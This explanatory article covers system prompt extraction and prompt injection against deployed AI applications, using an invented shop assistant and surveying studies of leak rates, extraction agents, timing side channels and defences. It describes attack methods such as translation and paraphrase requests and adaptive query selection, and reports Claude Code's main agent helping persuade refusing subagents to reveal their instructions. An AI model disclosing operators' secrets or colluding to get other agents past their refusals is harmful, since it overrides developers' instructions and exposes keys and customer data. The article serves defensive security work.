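# Protecting system prompts and internal tools in deployed AI applications

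## What hidden instructions and tool interfaces are, and why developers hide them

A system prompt is text that the developer of an AI application places before each conversation and normally hides from the user. It gives the language model a role, a tone, rules and directions for using other software. The same model can work as a tutor, a programming assistant or a shop clerk, depending largely on this text. Many applications also connect the model to tools, which are functions in ordinary code that perform tasks such as looking up an order, sending an e-mail or moving money. The developer gives the model written descriptions of these tools and usually hides them from the user too.

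A user can question the model, and the model may reveal its hidden instructions in its answer. Security researchers call this prompt extraction, whether the user recovers the system prompt word for word or only in substance. It overlaps with prompt injection, in which input makes the model follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. That input may be the user's own message or text in a web page or document that the model reads. An injection can make the model repeat its system prompt or, usually worse, use a tool.

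In an invented example, an online shop has a support assistant that serves both customers and staff. Its 40-line system prompt opens much like the sample in OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, with the model's role as a retail agent and a list of tasks it may help with. Further down are a key for the shop's payment service, a rule that the assistant may refund at most $100, and a note about an unannounced discount. The assistant has four tools: find_order looks up an order, issue_refund pays money back, search_help searches the help pages, and export_customers, which is for staff only, produces a file of customer records. In this first version, the refund limit and the staff-only rule exist only as sentences in the prompt.

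Forty lines is short for a commercial system prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. The prompts of chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. A simple classifier assigned 58% of the classified words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a check and nobody can verify that most of the files are faithful copies. But the gap is wide enough to remain even with a good deal of misclassification, and it supports the paper's claim that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values.

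### How one request is put together

A model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so it has to be sent the whole text each time. The host application, the ordinary code around the model, does most of this. When a customer asks where order 1047 is, for example, the host application takes the 40 lines of the prompt and adds the tool definitions, each of which contains a function's name, a description and a list of parameters. It then adds the conversation so far and any passages found by searching the help pages. All the text that the model receives for one answer is its context. The model provider's software turns the context into tokens, short pieces of text that the model processes as one long sequence.

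OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that tool definitions go into the system message, in a syntax the model learned in training, and that developers pay for them as input. Microsoft's *Understanding OpenAI functions* describes the same placement. According to OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, the user's messages and the assistant's replies normally alternate after the system message. Markers separate the developer's part of the sequence from the user's, and training inclines the model to give the developer's part more weight, but the model can still repeat any part of the sequence that it can obey.

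| Part of the context | Who can change it | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Application developer | No |
| Tool definitions | Application developer or, for an outside tool, the operator of its server | No |
| Conversation | User and model | Yes |
| Retrieved text | Whoever wrote the documents; the developer chooses the collection | Sometimes, as a citation |
| Tool calls | Model | Rarely |
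| Tool results | The tool, or the server that runs it | Mostly through the model's answer |

The host application and the provider's machines handle every row, so the shop's prompt isn't hidden from the company that runs the model. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to applications, often through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It receives the arguments of the calls made to it and doesn't need the rest. Users cannot edit the first two rows, but both users and strangers can add text below them. For example, if the buyer typed a delivery note with order 1047, find_order may return that note, and the model will read it in the same sequence as the shop's instructions.

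### One tool call, from request to result

The customer's question about order 1047 goes through the five steps that OpenAI lists for any tool call:

1. The host application sends the model the context, with the four tool definitions in it.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name find_order, the argument 1047 and an identifier for the call.
3. The host application reads the call and runs its own find_order function, which queries the order database.
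4. The host application adds the result to the context, under the same identifier, and sends a second request.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or returns another tool call, and the loop goes on.

Only step 3 accesses the database. The model produces only text, as it has since OpenAI introduced the feature in June 2023. Willison (2023) noted at the time that the developer's own code executes the function and passes the result back. Microsoft similarly tells customers of its Azure cloud service that the models formulate the calls, but "it's up to you to execute them".

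The shop's model doesn't need the payment key, because the function behind issue_refund can hold it. A tool call is only a request, and the host application can refuse it if a developer has written code to do so. The sample code in OpenAI's guide runs any function whose name it recognizes, which is enough for the sample's horoscope function but far from enough for refunds. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the declared format, but a request to refund $900 on a stranger's order can fit that format too.

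The missing checks are long-established ones in computer security. Authentication establishes who is making a request, including whether they are a customer or a member of staff. Authorization decides whether that requester may do this action on this object, for instance whether this customer may have a refund on order 1047. Least privilege limits what can go wrong by giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. In the shop's first version, the model receives the definition of export_customers every time, even though a customer asking about a parcel doesn't need that tool.

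### Why developers hide the text

Developers often include an instruction in the prompt to keep it secret. Patsakis and colleagues searched a subset of prompts covering all 62 vendors for language that defends against manipulation. They found some in the prompts of 35 vendors, most of which relied only on a nondisclosure instruction.

One motive is competition, since a good prompt takes work that a rival who obtains it can skip. Some evidence suggests that text moves between companies. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt of Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also occur in the prompt of another assistant, Cline, and the sentence that states the assistant's identity is the same apart from the name. The study that reports this overlap found it in only a few pairs and does not claim to show who copied from whom. Hiding a prompt may do only a little to protect a developer's lead, because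 companies that build for the same task seem to arrive at similar instructions without seeing each other's. The prompts of the coding agents Devin and Amp, for example, share almost no wording but scored 0.915 on a measure of similar meaning (1 would be identical). A stolen copy also goes out of date quickly, because prompts change by thousands of words from one release to the next.

Developers also worry that people who know the rules will get around them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of security risks that a non-profit foundation maintains for application developers, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Keeping such rules secret is weak protection even if the prompt never leaks. According to the same entry, attackers can work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching how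 it responds. For example, a customer can find the shop's $100 threshold by asking for refunds of different sizes.

Developers also hide instructions to avoid embarrassment. The best-known case is an early one. Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chat service on February 7, 2023, and the next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a prompt injection to obtain its instructions. They included the internal code name "Sydney" and a rule against disclosing it. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, repeated the result on February 9, and within a week Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge that the text was genuine. The disclosure consisted of a code name and some rules for the chatbot's behavior, but it made news because the chatbot had revealed information that Microsoft had instructed it to keep secret.

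Patsakis and colleagues criticize readers' tendency to treat leaked prompts as evidence of what a company really values. They compared five prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained at least 76% of the published text's five-word sequences, which is decent evidence that those leaks are largely real. In the fifth, it contained 38%. Most of the additional material concerned tools. Anthropic, at least, therefore already publishes much of what it tells its models about conduct, and what it leaves out is mainly operating instructions. Users may want to see more, since participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views, expressed strong preferences about what system prompts should contain.

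The last and least deliberate reason is that some prompts contain information that would do harm if anyone obtained it, such as passwords, access tokens or the address of a database. The shop's payment key is an example. Perhaps a programmer pasted it in while testing an early version and nobody took it out.

### The wording, the secrets and the authority

Talk of "protecting the prompt" runs together three assets that a developer can lose separately, and that call for different defences.

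The wording of the shop's system prompt covers how it is phrased, its tone, and its instructions for handling an angry customer. If the wording leaks, a competitor may borrow from it or a journalist may quote it. The shop cannot make the text secret again, but the leak does not make its accounts or its customers' data less safe.

The secrets are specific facts in the prompt that are valuable on their own. Anyone who copies the payment key can try it directly on the payment service, without going through the assistant, until the shop cancels it. The unannounced discount is also a secret, though a less serious one that lasts only until the shop announces it. Rewording the prompt would protect neither secret, and a leaked paraphrase would still reveal the discount.

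The tools' authority to read orders, pay out money or export the customer list comes from the accounts and permissions under which the host application runs its functions, not from the text that describes them. An attacker who reads the definition of export_customers learns that the tool exists and what arguments it takes, which is useful for planning, but still can't run it if the host application blocks the call. It is more serious if a customer persuades the model to call issue_refund on someone else's order. If the host application uses its own permissions to carry out anyone's request, the customer may get the money without having seen any of the prompt. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

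### OWASP's position, and the 2026 edition

The OWASP entry relies on much the same distinction. It says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. On this view, a leak mostly exposes a weakness that was already there, such as a password stored in the prompt or a scheme of roles and permissions that the model is supposed to apply. Authorization should not be left to a language model, because the checks have to work the same way every time and leave a record that someone can audit.

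The entry is inconsistent on this point. Its examples include internal rules as something to keep confidential, and it states that attackers who learn the bank's $5,000 limit can exceed it. That is true only if the limit is set only in the prompt. A bank whose payment system rejects larger transfers could publish the limit on its website. The argument fits the shop's discount less well, because nobody relies on the discount to enforce anything and the harm comes from people reading it. OWASP's advice to keep sensitive data out of the prompt still covers this case.

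OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the list in early August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document, the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and numbered LLM08. Its scope has grown from the system prompt to everything in the context that users do not see, including tool definitions and retrieved policy text. OWASP still advises developers, if anything more bluntly, to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, reports that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorization or policy. The shop's prompt can therefore still include a sentence about refunds, as long as something else enforces the limit.

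The same edition moved "Excessive Agency", the risk of giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, from sixth place to third, while hidden context fell from seventh to eighth. Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents one-quarter, so it mainly reflects expert opinion, though Invicti reports that the votes and incidents agree on excessive agency. These changes fit the view that what a model is allowed to do matters more than how its instructions are worded.

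The severity of an exposure depends on what the context contains and what relies on it staying hidden. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's summary of the new category, describes a range from informational to critical. An exposure is informational if the text contains no secrets or security logic, and critical if the text contains credentials or if authorization depends on its secrecy. The shop's 40 lines are at the critical end, chiefly because they include the payment key. Deleting the key would still leave a refund limit and a staff-only rule that nothing outside the model enforces.

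## How much secrecy survives when users can query the model

A useful system prompt always reveals something about itself, because developers write it to change the model's answers and users can read those answers. If the prompt makes any answer more or less likely, a user who asks the right question often enough can detect the change. Users could not tell two prompts apart if both made the model give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every possible question. But then the developer would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and if one were blank, the other would have no effect.

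How much users can learn about an instruction by querying the model depends on the instruction. A shop's refund limit is easy to find if the assistant applies it consistently. If a customer knows that the limit is a whole number of dollars up to 1,000, they can request a refund in the middle of that range and learn which half contains the limit. Repeating this with the remaining range finds the limit within ten requests, because 2^10 is 1,024. An instruction to sound apologetic is much harder to pin down. It changes how often certain phrases appear, so a customer would need many answers even to notice the change.

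Queries like these reveal what the prompt makes the assistant do, but not necessarily how the prompt is worded. The shop could state its refund rule in six words or in a paragraph with reasons. If the assistant behaves the same either way, users can't tell from its refund decisions which version the prompt contains.

The payment key, by contrast, plays no part in answers about parcels, so a customer could not infer it from them, however many they read. But the key is in the context, and the model can copy out any text there. A random string of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10^28 possible values (62^16), too many to guess, but a single answer that repeats the key reveals all of it. Text in the context can therefore leak even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour.

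In 2024, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced output2prompt, a language model trained to read an application's answers and write the prompt that probably produced them. It is now mainly of historical interest. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested it on 150 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, its reconstructions contained 0.34% of the originals' key terms, such as the names of roles, operations and constraints. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested it on five deployed assistants and scored the results for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. It averaged 0.420, against 0.703 for their own method. Both teams were presenting rival methods and had little reason to tune output2prompt, but their results agree.

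### Verbatim, semantic and functional recovery

Prompt extraction can be verbatim or semantic, with the same rules in other words. Functional recovery yields only a substitute prompt that makes a model behave like the original application, even if the two texts have little in common. Li and colleagues compare the original prompt θ with the recovered prompt θ′ in two ways. Fidelity is Sim(θ, θ′), the similarity of the texts. Functionality is Sim(y_θ, y_θ′), the similarity of the answers that the two prompts produce to the same questions.

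How accurately a user must recover the system prompt to defeat its secrecy depends on what the developer wants to hide. A paraphrase is enough to reveal a shop's discount, but a payment key is useless if even one character is wrong. A competitor who wants to copy the assistant can work from its behaviour alone.

Functional recovery is easy to overrate because much of an assistant's behavior comes from the underlying model. On chatbots, Li and colleagues' extraction method, ExtraHerO, beat the older methods by an average of 12.5% in fidelity but only 2.3% in functionality. Apparently GPT-4o gave fairly similar answers to general questions even when the recovered prompts varied considerably in quality. A rival who reproduces those answers hasn't necessarily obtained much of the developer's work.

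### How repeated attempts add up

A model's output is partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the user repeats it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 3%, a user who makes 50 attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

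| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt from 3% to 1% substantially lowers the risk from someone who tries 50 times, but 150 attempts bring the chance of at least one success back to 78%, the same as 50 attempts at 3%. The attempts can come from different people, and once one customer posts the shop's payment key on a forum, people the model refused can read it there.

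Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose that 3% is an average over many applications, of which three in a hundred leak on every attempt and the rest never leak. Fifty attempts then succeed against 3% of the applications, the same as one attempt would. Whenever some applications leak more easily than others, applying the formula to their average rate overstates how many will leak.

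Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found a similar spread when they directed an AI agent to extract a secret from several hundred models. After the weaker models had leaked it, they ran another 2,723 conversations (the sum of the figures in their breakdown) with the 50 or so that remained, roughly 54 each. If each conversation had had an independent 3% chance of success, about four in five of those models would have leaked the secret, but only one did.

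An attacker who learns from failed attempts can extract more of a prompt. JustAsk, an agent built by Zheng and colleagues, chooses among 28 approaches, half of which take a single message and half several. After each attempt, it updates the success rate r of the approach it used. It then picks the approach with the highest value of r + c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of attempts so far, n is the number made with that approach, and c is a constant. The second term favours approaches the agent has rarely tried. In a test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using a prompt the researchers knew, the best similarity to the true text rose from 0.756 with three attempts to 0.889 with ten. An agent that only made a plain request scored 0.80 with both three and ten attempts. The test covered a single model, but it illustrates why a low success rate on early attempts is a poor guide to what a persistent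 and adaptable user can extract.

### Leak rates in deployed applications

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito showed in *Effective prompt extraction from language models* (2023) that carefully written queries can recover hidden prompts. It was less clear how many real products were vulnerable. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited by Serpa and colleagues, found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were, but these are all chatbots that people configure within one product, OpenAI's ChatGPT.

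Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the application builders of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The applications were chosen to vary in popularity, function and category. The researchers took queries from public collections and sent each one ten times to every application. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. Rates by platform ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%, but the researchers do not say which platform had which rate. Because the queries were already public, anyone could have copied them and obtained much the same results.

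About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 553, had an instruction in the prompt not to disclose it. That figure alone doesn't prove that such instructions fail, because the researchers could not read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, and all of those may have had the instruction too. But even if they all did, 80% of the applications with the instruction leaked (553 of 689).

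Yang and colleagues also categorized the contents of the leaked prompts. All revealed the application's tasks and rules, but far fewer revealed more damaging information.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Material from the application's knowledge base, such as private documents | 4.7% |
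| The developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets: keys, private service addresses, system identifiers | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for defending the model against manipulation | 0.8% |

The 1.6% with access secrets amounts to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted in the key for Amap, a mapping service, so that the assistant could plan routes. This is the same mistake the shop made with its payment key. The developer cancelled the Amap key after the researchers reported the leak. Most developers whose prompts leaked lost only the wording. The 89% rate measures how often prompts leak and gives very little indication of how often a leak does serious harm.

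Verification is the study's weak point because the researchers had no copies of the real prompts. Where possible, they asked developers to confirm the leaks, but they do not report how many of the 368 they contacted did so. In the remaining cases, they counted a leak if at least seven of ten repetitions gave consistent content and two reviewers agreed. Consistency is decent evidence, but a model can also invent the same plausible instructions seven times out of ten. The rule also misses real leaks that appear in only one repetition of ten, which a patient user could still obtain. The sample consists of applications built with the platforms' own tools. A company that runs its own host application and checks its output may do better, but the study does not show whether it does.

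### How much depends on the model

Serpa and colleagues planted the secret themselves so that they could verify whether it had leaked. They gave every model the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. An attack succeeded only if the exact string appeared in an answer, and no model could produce it by luck. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It queried the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. The researchers fixed the list of 363 models on October 6, 2026.

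The agent obtained the secret string from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and another 17 were unusable, for instance because they produce only audio. Most of the successes took little ingenuity. A single translation request worked on 116 models, although the prompt expressly forbade revealing the secret through translation. Asking for a paraphrase in English worked on 67 more. The agent later obtained the string from another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. These counts do not rank the techniques, because each model left the pool once it leaked the string, so the agent tried later techniques only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. Similarly, the prominence of French among the successful requests does not show that French works better than other languages, because the agent tried it first.

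The "eight in ten" figure gives an old role-play model the same weight as a leading one. The models that did not leak include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. Other well-known models did leak, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Leading models seem to be getting better at resisting leaks, but not steadily, since GPT-5 did not leak while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

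Putting a key in the prompt of a model that did not reveal the secret string would still be rash. Each of those models resisted one agent, which ran on a model that itself leaked the string. As Serpa and colleagues stress, a failure to extract the secret shows only that the techniques they tried did not work. They also saw signs of a slower way to extract it from one of these models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Someone might be able to test guesses about the string by comparing how the model refused and which short fragments it would repeat. The argument from behaviour applies to refusals too, because a model that refuses a right guess differently from a wrong one reveals information about the string.

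The test also omits much of the context a secret would have in practice. The string had no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to reveal it if the prompt called it a payment key. The test included no tools, retrieved documents or long conversations, any of which could make leakage more or less likely. The experiment still does establish that in each of the 296 models, at least one user request overrode an explicit instruction from the developer.

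### When agreement stands in for proof

Zheng and colleagues report successful extraction from all 41 models they reached through OpenRouter. Their agent had up to 20 attempts per model and succeeded on the first with 85% of them. The researchers lacked the true prompt in most cases, so they judged success by how consistent the recovered texts were. They measured the similarity of texts recovered by repeating one approach and of texts recovered by different approaches, and counted an extraction as successful if the two scores averaged at least 0.7.

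The result depends heavily on that threshold. The rate is 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The researchers themselves graded only 2% of the texts as verbatim, all from one model, xAI's Grok. They graded another 29% as strong semantic recoveries, with specific rules and priorities, and the remaining 68% as weak ones, with a basic identity and general statements about being helpful, honest and harmless.

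There may have been no hidden prompt to recover. A developer who calls a model directly through its API normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer sends none, the context may contain only the question, unless the provider adds text. A model will still describe itself when asked, and its training makes the description fairly stable. Two such descriptions would agree and could pass the test even though nothing had leaked. The weak recoveries look very much like these self-descriptions.

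The mistaken identities support the same conclusion. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one. A provider is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to text from other companies' models in the training data, which is a good explanation, but it implies that the agent was recovering traces of training in those cases. Running the same procedure on a model known to have no system prompt would show how much agreement arises from self-description alone.

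Some evidence suggests that extracted text can closely match the real prompt. The text recovered from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt that xAI has published. The researchers also obtained 6,973 tokens of instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and its subagents. The main agent disclosed its instructions when asked directly, then helped persuade the subagents, which had at first refused. For one of these agents, the recovered text scored 0.94 for similarity to text that outsiders had taken from the downloadable program. In controlled tests, agreement between extraction attempts correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.94). All of these cases involved a real prompt, however, so they show that agreement is a good guide to accuracy when a prompt exists, but not that all 41 models had one.

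The results on deployed assistants are therefore more useful than the 100%. With 15 attempts on each, JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI, 0.680 on Perplexity Sonar, 0.671 on Codex CLI, 0.669 on Copilot CLI and 0.621 on Cursor's command-line agent. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so the researchers could compare the output with the actual prompt. The reference texts for the other three are harder for outsiders to check, and similarity scores are also flawed. Even so, an automated attacker seems able to recover a good part of a real prompt's substance within 15 attempts, though usually not the exact words.

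### Longer prompts and hidden outputs

Li and colleagues tested whether the length of commercial prompts makes them harder to extract. They sorted their 150 prompts into five levels, from a role description of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and ran an older extraction method against each level. As prompts got longer, the method's accuracy declined gradually on all five measures of fidelity. In a second test, the application showed users only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or the record of its tool calls. This also reduced recovery, most clearly in the meaning of whole sentences.

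This is mildly good news for the shop, whose customers see only final answers anyway, but the cause of the decline is uncertain. The longer prompts also had more structure, the upper levels included defences, and the longest prompts came from real products while the shorter ones were synthetic. Any of these could explain part of the decline. Length may also lower some scores without protecting anything important, because a short summary of a wordy prompt will miss most of its terms. The researchers suspect this happened with one agent, SeeAct, where the recovered text had a sentence-level similarity of 78% but contained only 4% of the key terms.

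The difficulty of extracting a prompt also depends on the attacker's method. ExtraHerO starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, compares each response with it, and aims the next query at whatever is missing. On chatbots it reached a sentence-level similarity of 75% and recovered 31% of the key terms, while the older methods reached at most 63% and 20%. Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers, and show the user actions more than text. The agents' complexity kept the older methods, which were designed for simple chatbots, from recovering any key terms in most cases. ExtraHerO, which was designed for agents, still recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent. All of these tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that also leaked the planted secret in the experiment by Serpa and colleagues, so a current model might resist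 better.

A recovered prompt can also help with the next attack. When Li and colleagues added the text recovered by ExtraHerO to a prompt injection against the chatbot, the injection succeeded in 76.67% of cases, compared with 13.33% without any recovered text. This comparison overstates the effect of the recovered text because the researchers also changed the wording of the injection. Text from output2prompt, which contained almost none of the key terms, still raised the rate to 40.67%, so some of the gain must come from the new wording or from simply having more text. The difference between 40.67% and 76.67% is better evidence that a more accurate copy of the prompt helps an attacker.

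### Timing leaks from shared caches

A user may learn something about a prompt from how quickly the model responds, without reading any output. To save computation, a model provider can store the intermediate calculations for the opening of one request in a prompt cache and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. The first word of the later response then arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, an outsider can send a guess and infer from the delay whether somebody else has recently sent the same opening.

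An attacker can use reply times to confirm guesses about cached text, but not to read unknown text directly. How much the attacker can recover depends on how much text must match before the cache speeds up the reply. If a short match is enough, the attacker could in principle extend a correct guess piece by piece. If a long block must match, the attacker has to guess the whole block, which is hopeless for a random key and feasible only for a prompt that is already largely known.

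The leak rates from applications and models do not include this channel, because Serpa and colleagues did not measure response times and the attackers in the other studies used only what the application returned. A provider can prevent one customer from testing another's prompt by keeping each customer's cache separate. The current risk therefore depends on whether the provider shares cached prompts between accounts, which the shop would have to check.

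## Deciding what in the prompt can be public

Since a determined user may be able to read any part of the prompt, the developer should decide in advance which parts would do harm in public. One simple way is to imagine each line on the shop's home page, where customers, competitors and thieves can see it. Some lines could go there today. The shop would prefer to keep others private but could tolerate a leak. Any line that would do harm there must be kept out of the prompt.

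### Sorting line by line

One line often mixes different kinds of content, so the developer first splits the prompt into single statements. For instance, a sentence that gives the payment key and explains when to use it contains both a secret and a harmless instruction. The developer then asks three questions about each statement, in this order, and stops at the first "yes".

1. Would the statement alone give a reader access, money or someone's private data, or spoil a plan that is valuable only while secret? Does any safeguard depend on users not knowing the statement, or on the model obeying it? If so, it must not be in the prompt.
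2. Would a leak cost the developer something, such as embarrassment or a little help to a competitor, but leave no key to cancel and no customer to notify? If so, the statement is preferably private but tolerable if leaked.
3. Would the developer be content to read the statement out to any customer who asked? If so, it may be published.

When two classes seem possible, the stricter one is safer. The shop's prompt sorts like this:

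| Statement in the shop's prompt | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's role and the tasks it may help with | May be published | Customers learn both by using the assistant |
| The assistant may refund at most $100 | May be published once the server enforces the limit | Customers can find the limit by asking for refunds |
| Tone, and what to do with angry customers | Preferably private | Awkward if customers read it, but useless to a thief |
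| Directions for using find_order, issue_refund and search_help | Preferably private | Helps an attacker plan but grants no access |
| Only staff may use export_customers | Must not be in the prompt | Nothing else protects the customer records |
| The payment key | Must not be in the prompt | Anyone who copies it can try it |
| The unannounced discount | Must not be in the prompt before the announcement | Customers who hear of it may postpone purchases |

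The refund limit can be public, with the same wording, once the shop's server rejects larger refunds. The discount can stay out of the prompt until the shop announces it, because the assistant has no use for it before then.

The developer also needs to reread the private-but-tolerable statements as a group, because they can do more harm together than singly. Tool names, arguments and the order in which the assistant uses the tools together give a fair description of how to attack it. The developer has to sort the statements again when the prompt changes. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of about 1,300 to 1,400 words added or removed per release in the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

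### What real prompts contain

Most of the text in commercial prompts seems to belong in the middle class. Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 prompts from four volunteer-maintained public collections, copied between June 17 and July 11, 2026. Of these, 155 were for chat assistants and 108 were for coding agents. The researchers kept near-duplicates but flagged them, and estimated that the corpus contained 370 distinct documents. Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts, and outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the other 376.

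Besides the 58% of classified words on tools and the 5% on safety policy, the researchers' classifier assigned 12.4% to formatting and style, 7.4% to memory and context, 2.9% to identity and 2.1% to legal matters. Only 0.2% dealt explicitly with separating trusted instructions from injected ones. Among 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or IMPORTANT, 639 concerned tools, 478 the safe editing of files and code, 76 the model's protection of itself or its instructions, and 56 harmful content. Most of this text resembles the shop's directions for its tools, which should preferably stay private.

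Very little of the corpus belongs in the forbidden class, at least for credentials. An automatic checker flagged possible secrets in four files, but the researchers read them and found only instructions about handling access tokens. Yang and colleagues did find access secrets in a small share of the leaked prompts they studied, but those came from applications people had made on app-building platforms, where pasting in a key is probably a more common mistake.

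The five pairs of published and leaked Claude prompts show which parts Anthropic makes public. On average, safety policy made up 34.5% of the published texts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while text on tools made up 17.1% and 57.2%. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives roughly 530 words on tools in the published texts and 11,600 in the leaked ones, and roughly 1,060 and 1,800 words on safety. Safety is therefore prominent in the published prompts mainly because Anthropic leaves out the tool instructions. Anthropic may also leave out some safety text, but the classifier is too unreliable to settle that, since only four of the six passages it labelled as safety policy in the check were safety policy.

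In May 2026, Kevin Schaul's *Washington Post* article "See the hidden rules behind AI" brought some of the same material to a wider public. It drew on prompts extracted by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist who also maintains the largest of the four collections in the study. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report on the article, his texts run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. One rule tells OpenAI's programming assistant Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless the user's question clearly calls for them. OpenAI apparently added it after users noticed that ChatGPT had become preoccupied with goblins. Publishing a rule like this looks comical, but it doesn't give anyone access to anything.

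Collections of leaked prompts are much weaker evidence about the companies than about what prompts are generally like. Most of the texts are unverified, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in another collection to compare them with. Collectors also edit the texts. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) reports that Johnson posted a new version of one Claude prompt that he had cleaned up to make it more "human-readable". He may have changed only the layout, but the cleaned-up file is not a direct record of what the model received.

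Comparing leaked versions over time can mislead even more. Between successive releases, the published prompts for Claude's Sonnet models gained or lost an average of 1,319 words. In a series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period, the average change was 15,049 words. Most of that difference probably reflects which parts each collector obtained, although Anthropic may also revise its unpublished tool instructions more often than the rest of the prompt.

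The corpus also leaves out every prompt that nobody extracted, so it cannot show how often secrecy works. Just over half of the files (210 of 407) come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and small developers may write quite different prompts. A prompt that describes a tool or states a rule does not prove that the tool was switched on or that the model followed the rule.

### Publishing or withholding

Companies differ in what they publish. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its chat assistants, the earliest from July 2024, and xAI has published one for Grok. The prompts for OpenAI's command-line tool Codex CLI are public, and in April 2026 Willison could name the two that seemed to produce a new feature. But in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own messages above a developer's instructions, and notes that the developer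 may not know they exist. Willison noticed such text in August 2025 while testing GPT-5, and wrote that he would be "much more comfortable" with it if he knew exactly what it contained. The shop may therefore not know everything its model provider has told the model, just as customers may not know what the shop has told it.

Users want more openness too. *Who Controls the Conversation?* combined an analysis of 1,309 prompts with studies of users. In those studies, 89% of participants wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) from RC Trust, the German research centre where one of the researchers works. Saying this in a survey takes little effort, and the figures do not show how many people would read a 3,000-word prompt. But users can still benefit if journalists and researchers read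 it.

Outsiders have found information in system prompts that users had reason to know. Fortune (2023) reported that a student named David An had extracted the instructions of Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which showed that the chatbot had access to location information. In 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A dated public record of the prompt lets anyone check for such changes. The record would not prove that the deleted instruction had caused the posts, but it would give investigators a starting point.

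Publication also removes the temptation to rely on secrecy. A shop that prints its refund limit on a help page has every reason to enforce the limit on its server, and a leak of that limit wouldn't embarrass it. Anthropic took a similar step after a user extracted a document from one of its models. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document on the model's values, which Anthropic had used in training rather than in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was real, and on January 21, 2026, it released the full text for anyone to reuse (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The release suggests that Anthropic didn't expect much harm from people reading it.

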